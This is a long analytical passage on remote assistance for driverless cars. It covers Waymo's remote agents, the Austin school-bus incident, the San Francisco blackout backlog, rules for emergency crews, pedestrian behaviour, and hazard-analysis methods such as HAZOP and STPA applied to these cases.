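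Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This ratio does not show how much the cars depend on the agents, and all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Motional reported that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that software improvements have since cut that share to about 6 per cent.

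Waymo argued that its software can't be judged well by the number of requests, because the cars resolve most of them on their own. That is fair, but the company could have published how many answers its cars act on. A letter from Senator Markey's office cites a 2021 news report in which an anonymous former Waymo operator described intervening about 30 times a day. This is one person's memory of a much earlier system, so it is a poor guide to the present fleet.

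Markey also asked about crashes and near-misses in which remote staff played a part. Motional reported none. Five weeks after the school-bus incident in Austin, Waymo withheld its answer as confidential.

### What the software can and cannot check

Six of the companies told Markey that their software always keeps the driving task, and Tesla makes an exception only for remote driving at low speed. All seven gave assurances that the software would ignore dangerous advice, according to the Office of Senator Markey. They have a good argument that the software on board should have the last word, since it has current sensor readings and a person who sees the road through a network connection may misjudge a gap. Aurora also requires its lorries to stay safe if nobody replies, for instance by pulling off the motorway.

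Waymo supports the claim with a video in which an agent suggests a route and the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter that route. Waymo chose the example, but the mechanism is believable because the software has measured the cyclist's position and speed and can calculate whether the cyclist's path will cross the car's.

A collision check would not have caught the mistake in Austin, because the car was not about to hit anything. The agent was wrong about the bus and its signals, which were the subject of the car's request for help. To reject the answer, the software would have had to override the agent with its own reading of the scene, but uncertainty in that reading may have triggered the request.

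The Office of Senator Markey concludes that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance. That conclusion holds if the assurance covers every kind of unsafe advice, but the incident does not contradict the narrower claim that the software will not follow advice into an obstacle it has detected. The NTSB has not yet explained how the agent's answer affected the software's decision.

Designers can set the software to require more evidence to move than to stay stopped. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software estimates a 90 per cent chance that a school bus has its signals on, and that agents answer wrongly 1 time in 100. In 1,000 such scenes, the signals are on in 900, and agents wrongly answer "No" in 9 of these. The signals are off in the other 100, and agents correctly answer "No" in 99. So 9 of the 108 "No" answers are wrong, or 1 in 12. If agents are wrong 1 time in 20,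 about a third of the "No" answers are wrong.

A car that drives on after every "No" would therefore pass loading buses far too often, even if agents are right 99 per cent of the time. Waiting would delay it by perhaps a minute. The software could instead ask a second agent. If both answer "No" and their errors are independent, the chance that the signals are on drops to about 1 in 1,100. But two people looking at the same blurred picture, or reading the same confusing question, can easily make the same mistake.

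According to Waymo's letter, an agent who makes a mistake immediately loses their certification and must retrain before answering live requests again. This may remove careless agents, but it would not fix a badly worded question, which the next agent would also receive.

### Answers that arrive late

A correct answer can also become wrong before the car acts on it. For example, the operator may say "go" for a gap in traffic that closes two seconds later. *LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to include this delay in the question itself. Its system shows the operator a view of the road from above, coloured by the probability of a collision at each spot if the decision takes effect after a given delay. The red areas, where a collision is more likely, spread as the delay grows. Before the car acts on the answer, its planning software rejects commands that are out of date or physically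 impossible.

They tested the system in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a right turn, a left turn and a merge into a lane with oncoming traffic. They ran 100 trials for each combination of manoeuvre, delay and method. A program played the operator, and withheld the manoeuvre if it perceived a collision probability above 30 per cent. In the comparison runs, the same program judged the scene as if its answer would take effect at once. The table gives the share of trials that ended in a collision for two of the manoeuvres.

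| Delay | Merge, delay ignored | Merge, LAVQA | Right turn, delay ignored | Right turn, LAVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 100% | 16% | 81% | 9% |
| 300 ms | 100% | 37% | 83% | 34% |
| 400 ms | 100% | 66% | 97% | 73% |

Xie and colleagues report that LAVQA can cut collisions more than eightfold, based on the right turn at 200 milliseconds. At 400 milliseconds, it cuts collisions in the same turn by only about a quarter. The collision rates are high because every trial put another vehicle in conflict with the car, so they do not predict crashes in ordinary traffic.

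The delays in the test are also much shorter than the seconds a human agent takes. If the benefit keeps shrinking at the rate it does between 200 and 400 milliseconds, little of it would be left by the time a person had read the question. The overlay might still help by showing an operator that it is too late for "go". For a moving car in traffic, the results support leaving the decision to the onboard software. Waymo already does this, and says in its letter that remote requests are not meant to help avoid collisions in real time.

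### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a remote agent first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but also that the outage caused a spike in requests and a backlog, and that the delayed answers added to congestion on already jammed streets.

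*SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car could account for several of these. Some of the stopped cars held up emergency crews, and the SFCTA, the county's transport authority, notes that the surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for those crews. A Waymo representative told a city hearing, "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

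This could happen without any fault in the cars. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. But the blackout caused many cars to send requests to the same group of people at the same time. Waymo's four remote centres can take over one another's work if one loses its staff or connection, but this helps little when all four are already busy.

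Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. Waymo promised both better emergency procedures and a fleet-wide software update that gives the cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. The update should reduce the number of requests to remote agents, but it also removes some human checks. Whether that makes the junctions less safe depends on how often agents had been catching mistakes, and Waymo's account includes no figure for this.

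In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith questions whether a car should count as level 4 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for help when a human driver would not. A level 4 car has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, and Smith thinks that standing in traffic should not qualify. He would arguably classify such a car as level 3. He also raises the possibility that agents were available but the cars rejected all their suggestions. Waymo's later account points to the backlog instead, but a stricter software check could well cause such rejections in another emergency.

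### How a queue builds

An adequate staff can become inadequate within minutes, as a simple calculation shows. The 70 agents and 3,000 cars are Waymo's figures, and the other numbers are assumptions. If an agent needs 30 seconds for each request, 70 agents can answer 8,400 an hour. If each car needs an answer once every two hours, or about once every 16 miles at Waymo's weekly mileage, the fleet sends 1,500 requests an hour and the agents are busy only 18 per cent of the time.

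Now suppose a blackout leads 1,000 of the cars to each send a request every five minutes. Together they send 12,000 requests an hour. Even if the rest of the fleet needs no help, the backlog grows by 3,600 requests an hour, or 60 a minute.

The number of stopped cars would not keep growing at that rate, because a car that is waiting for an answer does not send another request. If each car drives for five minutes after an answer before it needs the next one, the number of stopped cars levels off at about 300, and each waits a little over two minutes. But if jammed streets make the questions harder, so that each takes a minute to answer, twice as long as before, about 650 cars are stopped at any moment and the wait exceeds nine minutes, more than four times as long.

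Smith observed in pictures of the blackout that stopped cars can also block one another, so an agent may have to move one car before another can follow. He suspects that companies in general are poor at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would.

In the first version of the example, Waymo would need more than 100 agents to keep up with requests. Having each car send a request every ten minutes instead of every five would have the same effect, by cutting the total to 6,000 an hour. Changing the software is therefore a quick way to shorten the queue, but only if the cars can safely manage without the answers they would no longer request.

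Better sorting would help remote operators reach the most urgent cars first. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model that rates how urgently a car needs attention from 0 to 10 and summarises the scene, so that operators can catch up quickly when they switch between cars. The model's failure rate was about 20 per cent lower than that of a general-purpose model working from written descriptions of the same scenes. The test used recorded drives with altered plans, not a live queue.

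In a blackout, the scale can underrate the danger of a stopped car. It gives 10 to an immediate danger and 5 to a manoeuvre that is safe but inefficient. A car standing still in front of a fire engine might get only a 5, because the car itself will not hit anyone. A company would have to include the harm that a stopped car does to others in the score. Even a perfect ranking would not increase the number of requests that remote staff can answer per hour.

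### When the remote person drives

Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, to move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for somebody to reach it. A remote operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and cannot then drive it faster than 10. With a delay of 300 milliseconds, a car at 10 miles an hour travels about 1.3 metres before a command takes effect, compared with 4 metres at 30. The limit reduces the effect of the delay as well as the force of any impact.

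Remote operators have still hit objects. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, summarises a report that Tesla filed with NHTSA about a car stopped on a dead-end street in Houston. A remote operator drove it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 miles an hour. It was the first report in which Tesla listed the driver as remote, although two earlier incidents, in July 2025 and January 2026, had also involved remote intervention.

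Network delay probably does not explain the Houston crash, since a car at that speed covers less than a metre in a second. The operator may not have seen the stump. It is hard to judge how risky remote driving is from three incidents, because Tesla has not disclosed how often its operators drive remotely. The company's March 2026 letter to Markey also left out his question about crashes that involved remote staff, and two of the three incidents had happened by then.

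### Rules for remote staff

The United States had no federal standards for remote assistance when Markey's office published its findings on 31 March 2026. Companies can follow a voluntary guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group linked to SAE. Waymo reports that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, confirmed in 2025 that Waymo follows the guide. Zoox operates under a federal exemption that explicitly permits remote guidance and requires training and reporting. California also requires training for remote staff, and Nuro wrote that the state reviews the company's California-based assistants and adds them to its permits.

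German law is more specific. According to Shi and colleagues, it has required since 2021 that a level 4 vehicle on public roads have a human "technical supervisor". The supervisor can approve or suggest a manoeuvre, but the vehicle must check it and refuse if it could endanger anyone. The supervisor need not watch continuously, but after the vehicle moves itself to a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must find out why before the vehicle leaves that state. This is a sensible precaution for a single car, though it could lengthen the queue if hundreds stopped at once. A separate German ordinance has also permitted remote driving since December 2025, for a five-year trial period.

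Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) also announced that he was drafting a bill with standards for remote workers' location and qualifications, network delay and reporting. A rule on location would not have changed what happened in Austin, because the agent involved was in Michigan. The reporting requirement could be the most useful part, if it made companies count the wrong answers their staff give, the share of those answers that cars act on, and the longest waits in the busiest hours.

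## What can a design ask of bystanders, passengers and emergency crews?

A driverless car is usually designed to rely on help from the people around it, who, unlike remote agents, have not agreed to give it. Pedestrians have to judge whether the car is about to stop. Passengers have to get out at the end of the trip and shut the door. If the car stalls in front of a fire engine, somebody on the street may have to move it.

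Drivers behind the car have to react when it stops for no obvious reason. At 30 miles an hour, a driver following one second behind is about 13 metres back. If the car mistakes a plastic bag for a hazard and brakes as hard as it can, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit it even after braking just as hard. If the car slows by only 3 metres per second every second, the same driver has room to stop. Designers can therefore protect the driver behind by making the car brake gently when it is unsure whether a hazard is real, but Uber's software held back its brakes for a similar reason in Tempe, where the hazard was real.

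Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf advise engineers to find out whether people can do what a design needs of them (*Considering human/machine interactions*, the University of York's guidance on cars). Their example is the driver of a partly automated car, but the advice applies equally to people who never chose to deal with the car.

### Passengers who do not answer

Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo on a six-minute trip home in Los Angeles. A remote assistant repeatedly tried to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911, and firefighters opened the door to check on him nearly an hour after the trip had ended (Carlson and Lung, 2026, *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls*). Austin's emergency services recorded 99 such "sleeper" calls in Waymo's first nine months there, about one every three days.

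A remote assistant can talk to a passenger and look through a camera inside the car, but cannot shake the passenger's shoulder. A silent passenger may be asleep, drunk or having a stroke, and these can look much the same on a screen. Company rules often require a 911 call at that point, and the emergency crew has to assume the worst. A taxi driver could usually find out in seconds whether the passenger was ill, but in a robotaxi a public emergency crew has to do it.

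The call is still the right choice when a passenger doesn't respond. If 1 in 50 unresponsive passengers needed urgent treatment, that would be about two of Austin's 99. Sending Waymo's roadside staff instead of an ambulance could delay treatment for those two. A better option is probably to prevent some of the calls by waking passengers with bright lights and a loud chime shortly before they arrive.

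Passengers also forget to shut the door, and a Waymo will not drive itself while a door is open. Companies pay nearby gig workers to close the doors, according to Carlson and Lung. Unlike most bystanders, these workers can decline the task and are paid for doing it.

### Emergency crews who have to move a car

During San Francisco's blackout in December 2025, many Waymo cars stalled while waiting for overloaded remote staff. According to SFCTA, at least three of the cars got in the way of emergency crews. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed fire crews dealing with two fires, one of which had caused the blackout. A committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the blackout on 2 March 2026.

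People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and first responders handled at least two of those removals. City officials complained that Waymo had been slow to respond to emergency services and other city staff, in one case taking almost an hour. They said removing the cars was not the city's job. Waymo's representatives acknowledged this and agreed that first responders were being relied on too much.

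The count of two removals out of 63 leaves out the time a crew loses when it has to wait for somebody else to move the car or has to find another route. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, so they could not work out the total delay.

Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) shows why moving a car takes time. An officer who wants to drive it away has to:

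1. Call Waymo's hotline, scan a code on the car's window, or press a button on the steering wheel.
2. Give their name and agency, and identify the car if calling the hotline.
3. Ask Waymo's staff to authorise manual driving, and prove their identity if asked.
4. Check that the car has changed mode, for example by trying to change gear.

The officer cannot release the parking brake until Waymo's staff give that authorisation. An officer can keep the car still by opening a door, but needs the company's help to move it out of the way. That help may come too late in an emergency that also overloads the company, as the blackout did.

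The procedure worked fairly well after a shooting in Austin in March 2026, although it took up the time of a police officer at the scene. A Waymo had stopped sideways across a road while attempting a U-turn, with an ambulance behind it. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), the officer scanned the code and got into the car about 30 seconds later. He took nearly another minute to switch off the automation and drive the car into a garage. Waymo says the whole episode took less than three minutes. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) reports that the ambulance took another route and that officials said there were no serious consequences.

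In Dallas, a deputy constable found an empty Waymo partly blocking the fire engines' route to a gas explosion that killed three people. Firehouse's *Waymo Car Blocks Dallas First Responders from Getting to Explosion* describes him shouting at the car to go forward, then pressing the passenger support button. The employee who answered told him the system seemed to have "a minor issue".

On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. It said the cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the failure to handle them a "functional insufficiency". Developers should therefore treat emergency scenes as part of a city car's operating domain and not expect fire crews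 to act as the car's fallback.

### What Texas requires

Texas has regulated these encounters since 28 May 2026, when it began enforcing a 2025 law. A company needs the state's authorisation to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver, and must give the police a plan for emergency crews. Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* requires the plan to explain how to reach a support specialist while the car is operating, how to remove and tow the car safely, and how to tell whether it is driving itself. The plan must also include any other hazard information the company considers necessary. Each day of operating without the authorisation or the plan is a separate offence.

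The law mostly requires companies to give emergency crews instructions. It sets no time limit for answering a crew's call or clearing the road. Its definition of a minimal risk condition mentions only the risk of a collision, so a car that stops safely across an ambulance's path could meet that definition.

In February, the Texas state police (DPS) web page *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed 18 separate plans for crews to learn. A firefighter can hardly memorise them all, so a common procedure, with the same code in the same place on every vehicle, would probably help more than better-written plans.

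The state's powers are narrow too. According to TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), the motor vehicle department can act against a company only if its vehicle operates in a way that could cause serious bodily injury. A blocked ambulance might qualify, but the department would need evidence that the delay was likely to harm somebody. It must then give the company a reasonable time to fix the problem before suspending its authorisation, although it can suspend immediately over missing paperwork. Cities cannot add their own rules, because Texas has barred them from regulating driverless cars since 2017 (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Local police can still enforce traffic law, and the public can now complain to the state online, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

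San Francisco officials want Waymo's cars to obey geofences, electronic boundaries that would keep them out of an emergency scene. A crew or dispatcher would then have to draw one boundary instead of dealing with each car that arrived.

### Will pedestrians exploit a cautious car?

Pedestrians often give way to cars even when they have priority, because the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone. The planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball argues in Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that driverless cars take away this reason for caution. He compares crossing a road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A pedestrian who knows that the car will always swerve or stop can cross "with impunity" as long as the car has room to brake.

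Suppose, for illustration, that crossing immediately saves a pedestrian 10 seconds, and that the pedestrian considers being hit as bad as losing 10 million seconds. If 1 human driver in 10,000 fails to stop, the average loss from stepping out is 1,000 seconds, far more than the 10 saved, so the pedestrian waits. If only 1 driverless car in 10 million fails to stop, the average loss is 1 second, so the pedestrian crosses. Making the car safer therefore gives people more reason to step in front of it. Millard-Ball expects this to slow driverless cars in cities and perhaps discourage people from using them, according to UC Santa Cruz. It could also cause injuries if a pedestrian misjudges the braking distance or mistakes a human-driven car for a driverless one.

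Several experiments support the prediction. In the driving game in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), players met a car that reversed out of their way even when it had priority. Once they realised this, they tended to take advantage at every opportunity, although they knew it was unfair. Another group faced a car that punished this in the next round, and most soon stopped. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* reports that people crossed improperly in front of automated cars more often when they expected less risk from those cars than from human drivers. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), participants acting as drivers passed an automated car more often as they gained experience with it.

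Other evidence suggests that people are more careful at first. Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid a driver in a car-seat costume and drove past 67 people at a crossing and a traffic circle. Pedestrians reported seeing no driver but still managed the encounter. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites a virtual-reality experiment in Leeds in which 20 people were less likely to cross if they thought a car was automated. It also cites a Chinese survey of 589 people in which those with greater trust in automated cars were more willing to cross in front of them. Trust may well grow as the cars become familiar, so early caution is a poor guide to later behaviour.

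The prediction also depends on driverless cars reliably giving way. In one week, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars failing to stop for him as he crossed a street in San Francisco, according to Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross.

One proposed remedy is to make the car slightly unpredictable. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested this with a small self-driving pod. Whenever the pod and a pedestrian were due to reach the same spot at the same time, its software chose every half second between full speed and half speed. The pod was more likely to slow down as the two got closer, but there was always some chance that it would not.

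Each of 27 people made 20 crossings, and the pedestrian went first in 57 per cent of the conflicts. That figure is weak evidence about exploitation, because the experimenters moved the pod's starting point closer after a pedestrian won and further away after a loss, which kept the contests even. People behaved as if a collision were only as bad as losing about 3 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that they were avoiding uncomfortable closeness as well as contact. But the pod moved at only 0.2 metres a second, and a person on board could stop it instantly. The experimenters made three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved admitted that they were testing this safeguard.

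A city car with this software would sometimes keep going to deter pedestrians from stepping in front of it. A regulator could hardly accept this where the law requires the car to give way. It also might not deter everyone. *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* (Wang, 2025) reports that a crowd in San Francisco cheered as men climbed on a Waymo, while three of the cars stood stalled. The men were not trying to save time, so a threat of delay would have been irrelevant.

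### Displays on the outside of the car

Showing pedestrians what the car is about to do is a gentler way to influence them. According to Waymo (2024), its cars use a symbol on a roof sensor display to show pedestrians that they are giving way.

Displays change pedestrians' behaviour. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle--Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) found that people decided faster and started crossing earlier when a car announced that it would yield. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) surveyed 153 people. With a display, the share who said they would wait for the car to stop before crossing fell from 41 to 30 per cent, and the share who said they would cross once sure the car had detected them rose from 22 to 28 per cent.

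Crossing faster is convenient but not necessarily safer. A pedestrian who steps out on seeing a symbol, instead of waiting for the car to stop, depends on the display being right. The symbol may also be meant for another pedestrian, and it doesn't show whether a second car is coming in the next lane. According to the 2024 review, people in these experiments may also come to expect the car always to stop, because in many of the experiments it always did.

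The same review found that slowing down early also shows that a car is giving way, and that pedestrians feel comfortable with it. Early slowing seems a better basis for a safety requirement. Pedestrians already know what a slowing car means, and if one misreads it, the car is at least moving more slowly.

### How much care can a designer assume?

Some engineers would say that a safety requirement must hold whatever bystanders do. Bystanders did not agree to take part, and they include small children and drunk people. Their habits also change, so an assumption about them that is true when a car goes on sale may be false three years later.

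No moving car could meet this standard if it were taken literally. Suppose a car must be able to stop for anyone who steps out from behind a parked van 5 metres ahead. If it reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it cannot go faster than about 12 miles an hour past any parked van. At 30 miles an hour, it would need about 20 metres to stop. Even at 12 miles an hour, it would hit someone who stepped out 1 metre ahead.

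The opposing position is that a designer may assume ordinary care from other people, as everyone does when judging human drivers. Nobody expects a driver to avoid a person who jumps out at the last moment, and car engineers already score how easily other people could avoid harm. According to Slashdot, Waymo used a similar argument to defend its cars' behaviour at crossings, saying that a car might not stop if the cars beside it don't. Philip Koopman replied that Waymo's cars could stop conspicuously and encourage other drivers to do the same.

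A company that wants the public to treat its cars like other traffic should also make them respond to people as human drivers do. People take care around drivers partly because drivers respond to them. A driver can see a firefighter waving and move over, and NHTSA points out that drivers who impede emergency crews face fines and even jail.

A design can reasonably assume that people will take the care they already take, such as not stepping in front of a car that has no room to stop, if the company keeps checking that they do. If the design gives people a new task, such as decoding a symbol or calling a hotline, the company needs evidence that they will do it in time, and the outcome must be safe if they don't.

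The same distinction applies away from roads. Suppose a hospital robot carries linen along corridors and stops whenever somebody is in its way. Staff will step round it, as they do with trolleys. A patient with a walking frame may be unable to, so the robot has to back up or wait in an alcove. The robot might also stop beside a bed parked against the wall. In a corridor 2.4 metres wide, a robot 0.7 metres wide and a bed 1 metre wide leave a gap of 0.7 metres, which is too narrow for a resuscitation team pushing another bed. The team needs to be able to push the robot aside immediately, without a password or a call to the supplier.

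## Can the deviations be found before the system is used?

No one has reported that any part of the Waymo car had failed when it drove past the school bus in Austin, so a team that analyzed only component failures might never have foreseen the incident. To find such deviations in advance, engineers have to study the interactions between the software and the people it depends on.

The main safety standard for car electronics suggests brainstorming, checklists and studies of how individual parts fail. According to Hawkins, in *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, none of these works particularly well for driverless cars, mainly because the cars meet so many different situations. Developers mostly use two other methods, HAZOP and STPA, and York's safety manual adds a table for analysing decisions. The Austin case can illustrate all three. The NTSB has not published an analysis of this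 kind or explained the agent's "No", so any cause these methods suggest is only a possibility.

### HAZOP: a guideword for each exchange

Chemical engineers developed HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, in the 1960s to find out what could go wrong with the flow of materials through a plant. A team takes one flow at a time and combines it with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For "no" and cooling water, for example, the team asks what would happen if the water stopped. For each plausible deviation, the team records possible causes, effects and existing protection, then recommends changes if the protection is too weak.

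The same procedure works for flows of information, although the guidewords need new meanings. For software that detects objects, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that "more" could mean detecting two objects where there is one, and "other than" could mean mistaking one kind of object for another. They propose extra guidewords, including "erroneous but credible".

Two exchanges matter most in the Austin case. The car sends pictures and a question to the agent, and the agent sends back an answer.

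| Guideword | Pictures and question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| No | The request reaches nobody, so the car waits | The agent never answers, and the software treats silence as permission |
| Late | The pictures show the bus before its stop arms came out | "No" was right when the agent sent it, but the arms have come out since |
| Other than | The pictures show a different vehicle | The agent presses the wrong button |
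| Erroneous but credible | The pictures cut off the stop arms, so the bus seems to be parked | The agent misjudges the scene and answers "No" |

The team then works through each deviation. It was 7:55 on a January morning, so low sun could have washed out the bus's red lights and contributed to a mistaken "No". The traffic could also have contributed, because four vehicles had already driven past the bus by the time the agent answered. The mistaken answer leads the car to pass the bus while children are boarding. A collision check would not prevent this, so the team might recommend asking about the vehicle and its signals in separate questions.

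"Erroneous but credible" is the most useful guideword here. Software can easily detect a missing or garbled answer, but it can't easily detect a wrong "No", because "No" is one of the two answers it expects. *Safety Analysis of Human Machine Interactions in Remotely Operated Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Hasbullah and Theotokatos, 2025) recommends checking that an operator's input falls within an acceptable range, but the agent's "No" would have passed that check.

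HAZOP covers only the exchanges the team has drawn. If the diagram includes the car but leaves out the remote centre, the team won't get to the agent by applying the guidewords. The team also has to consider the surroundings, because a mistaken "No" is harmless if the bus is empty and parked. Hawkins describes one approach that combines guidewords with descriptions of traffic scenes, but notes that engineers have little guidance on adapting the guidewords to driverless cars or on taking the scene into account.

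### York's table: a row for each possible decision

Hawkins and colleagues start from a decision instead of an exchange. Engineers first break a situation into steps. At some steps the system needs a fact, which the engineers write as a yes-or-no question, such as whether an obstacle is in a robot's path. At others it has to choose what to do. For each choice, the engineers make a table that combines the real state of the world, the system's belief about it and the available options, then work out the outcome of every row.

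In York's example, a robot can continue, slow down, go round an object or stop. If the robot detects an object ahead, going round it is safe, but stopping might block the corridor. If it doesn't detect the object, it has no reason to go round it and will hit it if it continues. Detecting something that isn't there can also be dangerous. A car that stops at a roundabout for a non-existent cyclist may be hit from behind.

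The school bus version has eight rows, one for each combination of the signals' actual state (on or off), the state the software registers (on or off), and the car's action (wait or go). In two of the rows, the car passes a loading bus. In one, the software wrongly registers the signals as off, which may be what happened in January 2026. In the other, the software correctly registers them as on, but the car goes anyway. The software fault of autumn 2025 is closer to this second case, because those cars had already stopped for the bus.

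The team then writes each dangerous row as a hazardous scenario. Hawkins and colleagues leave the system's belief out of these scenarios because they regard a false belief as only a possible cause. Both dangerous rows therefore become the same scenario, in which a car facing a school bus that is loading children proceeds. This is reasonable because the children are in equal danger either way, but the table has no column for where a belief came from.

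This omission matters for remote assistance. York's table covers the software's decisions, and the accompanying text assumes that no human operator is available to deal with unusual situations. The manual discusses people mainly as candidates to take over control, but nobody took over in Austin. To cover remote assistance, the table needs a column for the agent's answer. If the car asks only when it is unsure, the table can leave out the car's belief. In the version below, "late" means a "No" that was correct when the agent gave it but may since have become wrong.

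| Signals when the car acts | Agent's answer | Outcome if the car waits | Outcome if the car goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Yes | Safe | HAZARDOUS: the software ignores a correct answer |
| On | No | Safe | HAZARDOUS: the software accepts a wrong answer |
| On | Late | Safe | HAZARDOUS: the software acts on an outdated answer |
| On | None | Safe | HAZARDOUS: the software treats silence as permission |
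| Off | Yes | Possible obstruction | Safe |
| Off | No | Possible obstruction | Safe |
| Off | Late | Possible obstruction | Safe |
| Off | None | Possible obstruction | Safe, but only by luck |

The four hazardous outcomes look the same to a bystander, but they need different remedies. Retraining agents could reduce wrong answers, but it would not fix software that proceeds when it gets no answer.

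Engineers next turn the hazardous rows into safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues recommend a fixed form of words, in which "while" introduces a continuing state, "when" introduces an event, and "shall" introduces the required response. Two requirements for the school bus could be:

- While a stopped vehicle ahead may be a school bus with its signals on, when a remote agent answers "No", the car shall stay stopped until a separate source confirms that the signals are off.
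- While the car is waiting for an answer about a possible school bus, when 10 seconds have passed since it sent its pictures, the car shall disregard any answer to them, stay stopped and send new pictures.

The requirement for a separate source deals with wrong answers, and the time limit deals with late and missing ones. Neither covers software that ignores a correct "Yes", so the basic rule to stay stopped for a loading bus is still needed.

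The wording also needs definitions. Hawkins and colleagues warn that identical backup components fail on the same inputs, so a second agent looking at the same blurred picture should not count as a separate source. The 10-second limit is a compromise. An agent who needs five seconds to look and decide can usually meet it, but a bus can put its stop arms out in less than 10 seconds, so the car's own cameras would have to keep checking for changes.

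Both requirements would also add to the agents' work, which could be a serious problem in another blackout. But they are easy to test. Testers could park a bus on a closed road, have an agent deliberately answer "No", and see whether the car moves.

### STPA: who controls what, and what they believe

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts start by naming the losses they want to prevent, such as the death of a child, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing which people and components give instructions to which others, and what information comes back.

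In the Austin case, Waymo's managers train the agents and write the questions. An agent sends answers to the car's software, which controls the brakes and motor, and the car sends pictures back to the agent. The agent does not drive the car, but a "No" could act as permission to proceed, so the answer belongs in the diagram as a control action. The team then considers four ways each control action can be unsafe.

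| Kind of unsafe control action | Example for permission to proceed |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The signals are off, but nobody answers and the car blocks the lane |
| Given when it is unsafe | The agent answers "No" while the signals are on |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The agent answers before looking at every picture |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The software still relies on the "No" after the bus has put its arms out again |

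The last kind is easy to overlook because an agent answers "No" in an instant, but the software needs a rule for how long that answer remains valid.

Finally, the team looks for causes. An extension of STPA for human controllers helps by modelling what the person knows, intends and believes about the system. Analysts look for missing or unclear feedback, mistaken beliefs about how the system behaves, and errors in procedures or instructions. Applied to the agent, this could suggest several explanations for a wrong "No":

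- The agent thought "active signals" meant the bus's turn indicators.
- The agent believed the car would check the answer against its own cameras before moving.
- Nothing on the screen showed that the car would drive on after a "No".
- The training materials described another state's rules for school buses.

The software's designers might have assumed that agents would answer "No" only when they were certain. If the agent expected the software to catch mistakes, each side would be relying on the other to make the final check. A team using only guidewords or York's table could easily miss this, because both focus on whether the answer is right, not on what the agent expects the answer to do. One remedy would be to tell the agent, beside the "No" button, that pressing it will make the car pass the bus.

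The search for causes is also the hardest part of STPA. Hawkins writes that it depends heavily on engineers' knowledge and experience and has no systematic method. Two competent teams could draw the same diagram but come up with different beliefs for the agent.

### Following both sides through time

All three methods divide an encounter into separate exchanges, decisions or instructions. Other methods keep the order of events and follow the person and the software together.

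Human-System Interaction in Autonomy (H-SIA) is one such method. Its developers wanted a method that could handle ships whose level of autonomy changes during a voyage, and first applied it to ship collisions in *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety*. Ramos, Thieme and colleagues (2020) then extended it to other systems in *A generic approach to analysing failures in human – System interaction in autonomy*. They argued that conventional methods often examine the people, the software or the equipment alone. *Human-System Concurrent Task Analysis* (2020) applies part of the method to a remotely operated underwater vehicle.

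One of H-SIA's two main parts is an event sequence diagram, which starts with something that goes wrong or needs a response and branches according to what happens next. For the school bus, it could start with a car that stops and cannot determine whether the bus's signals are on. Later branches would depend on whether the agent answers correctly and whether the software rejects a wrong answer. Each path ends with the car either waiting or passing the bus.

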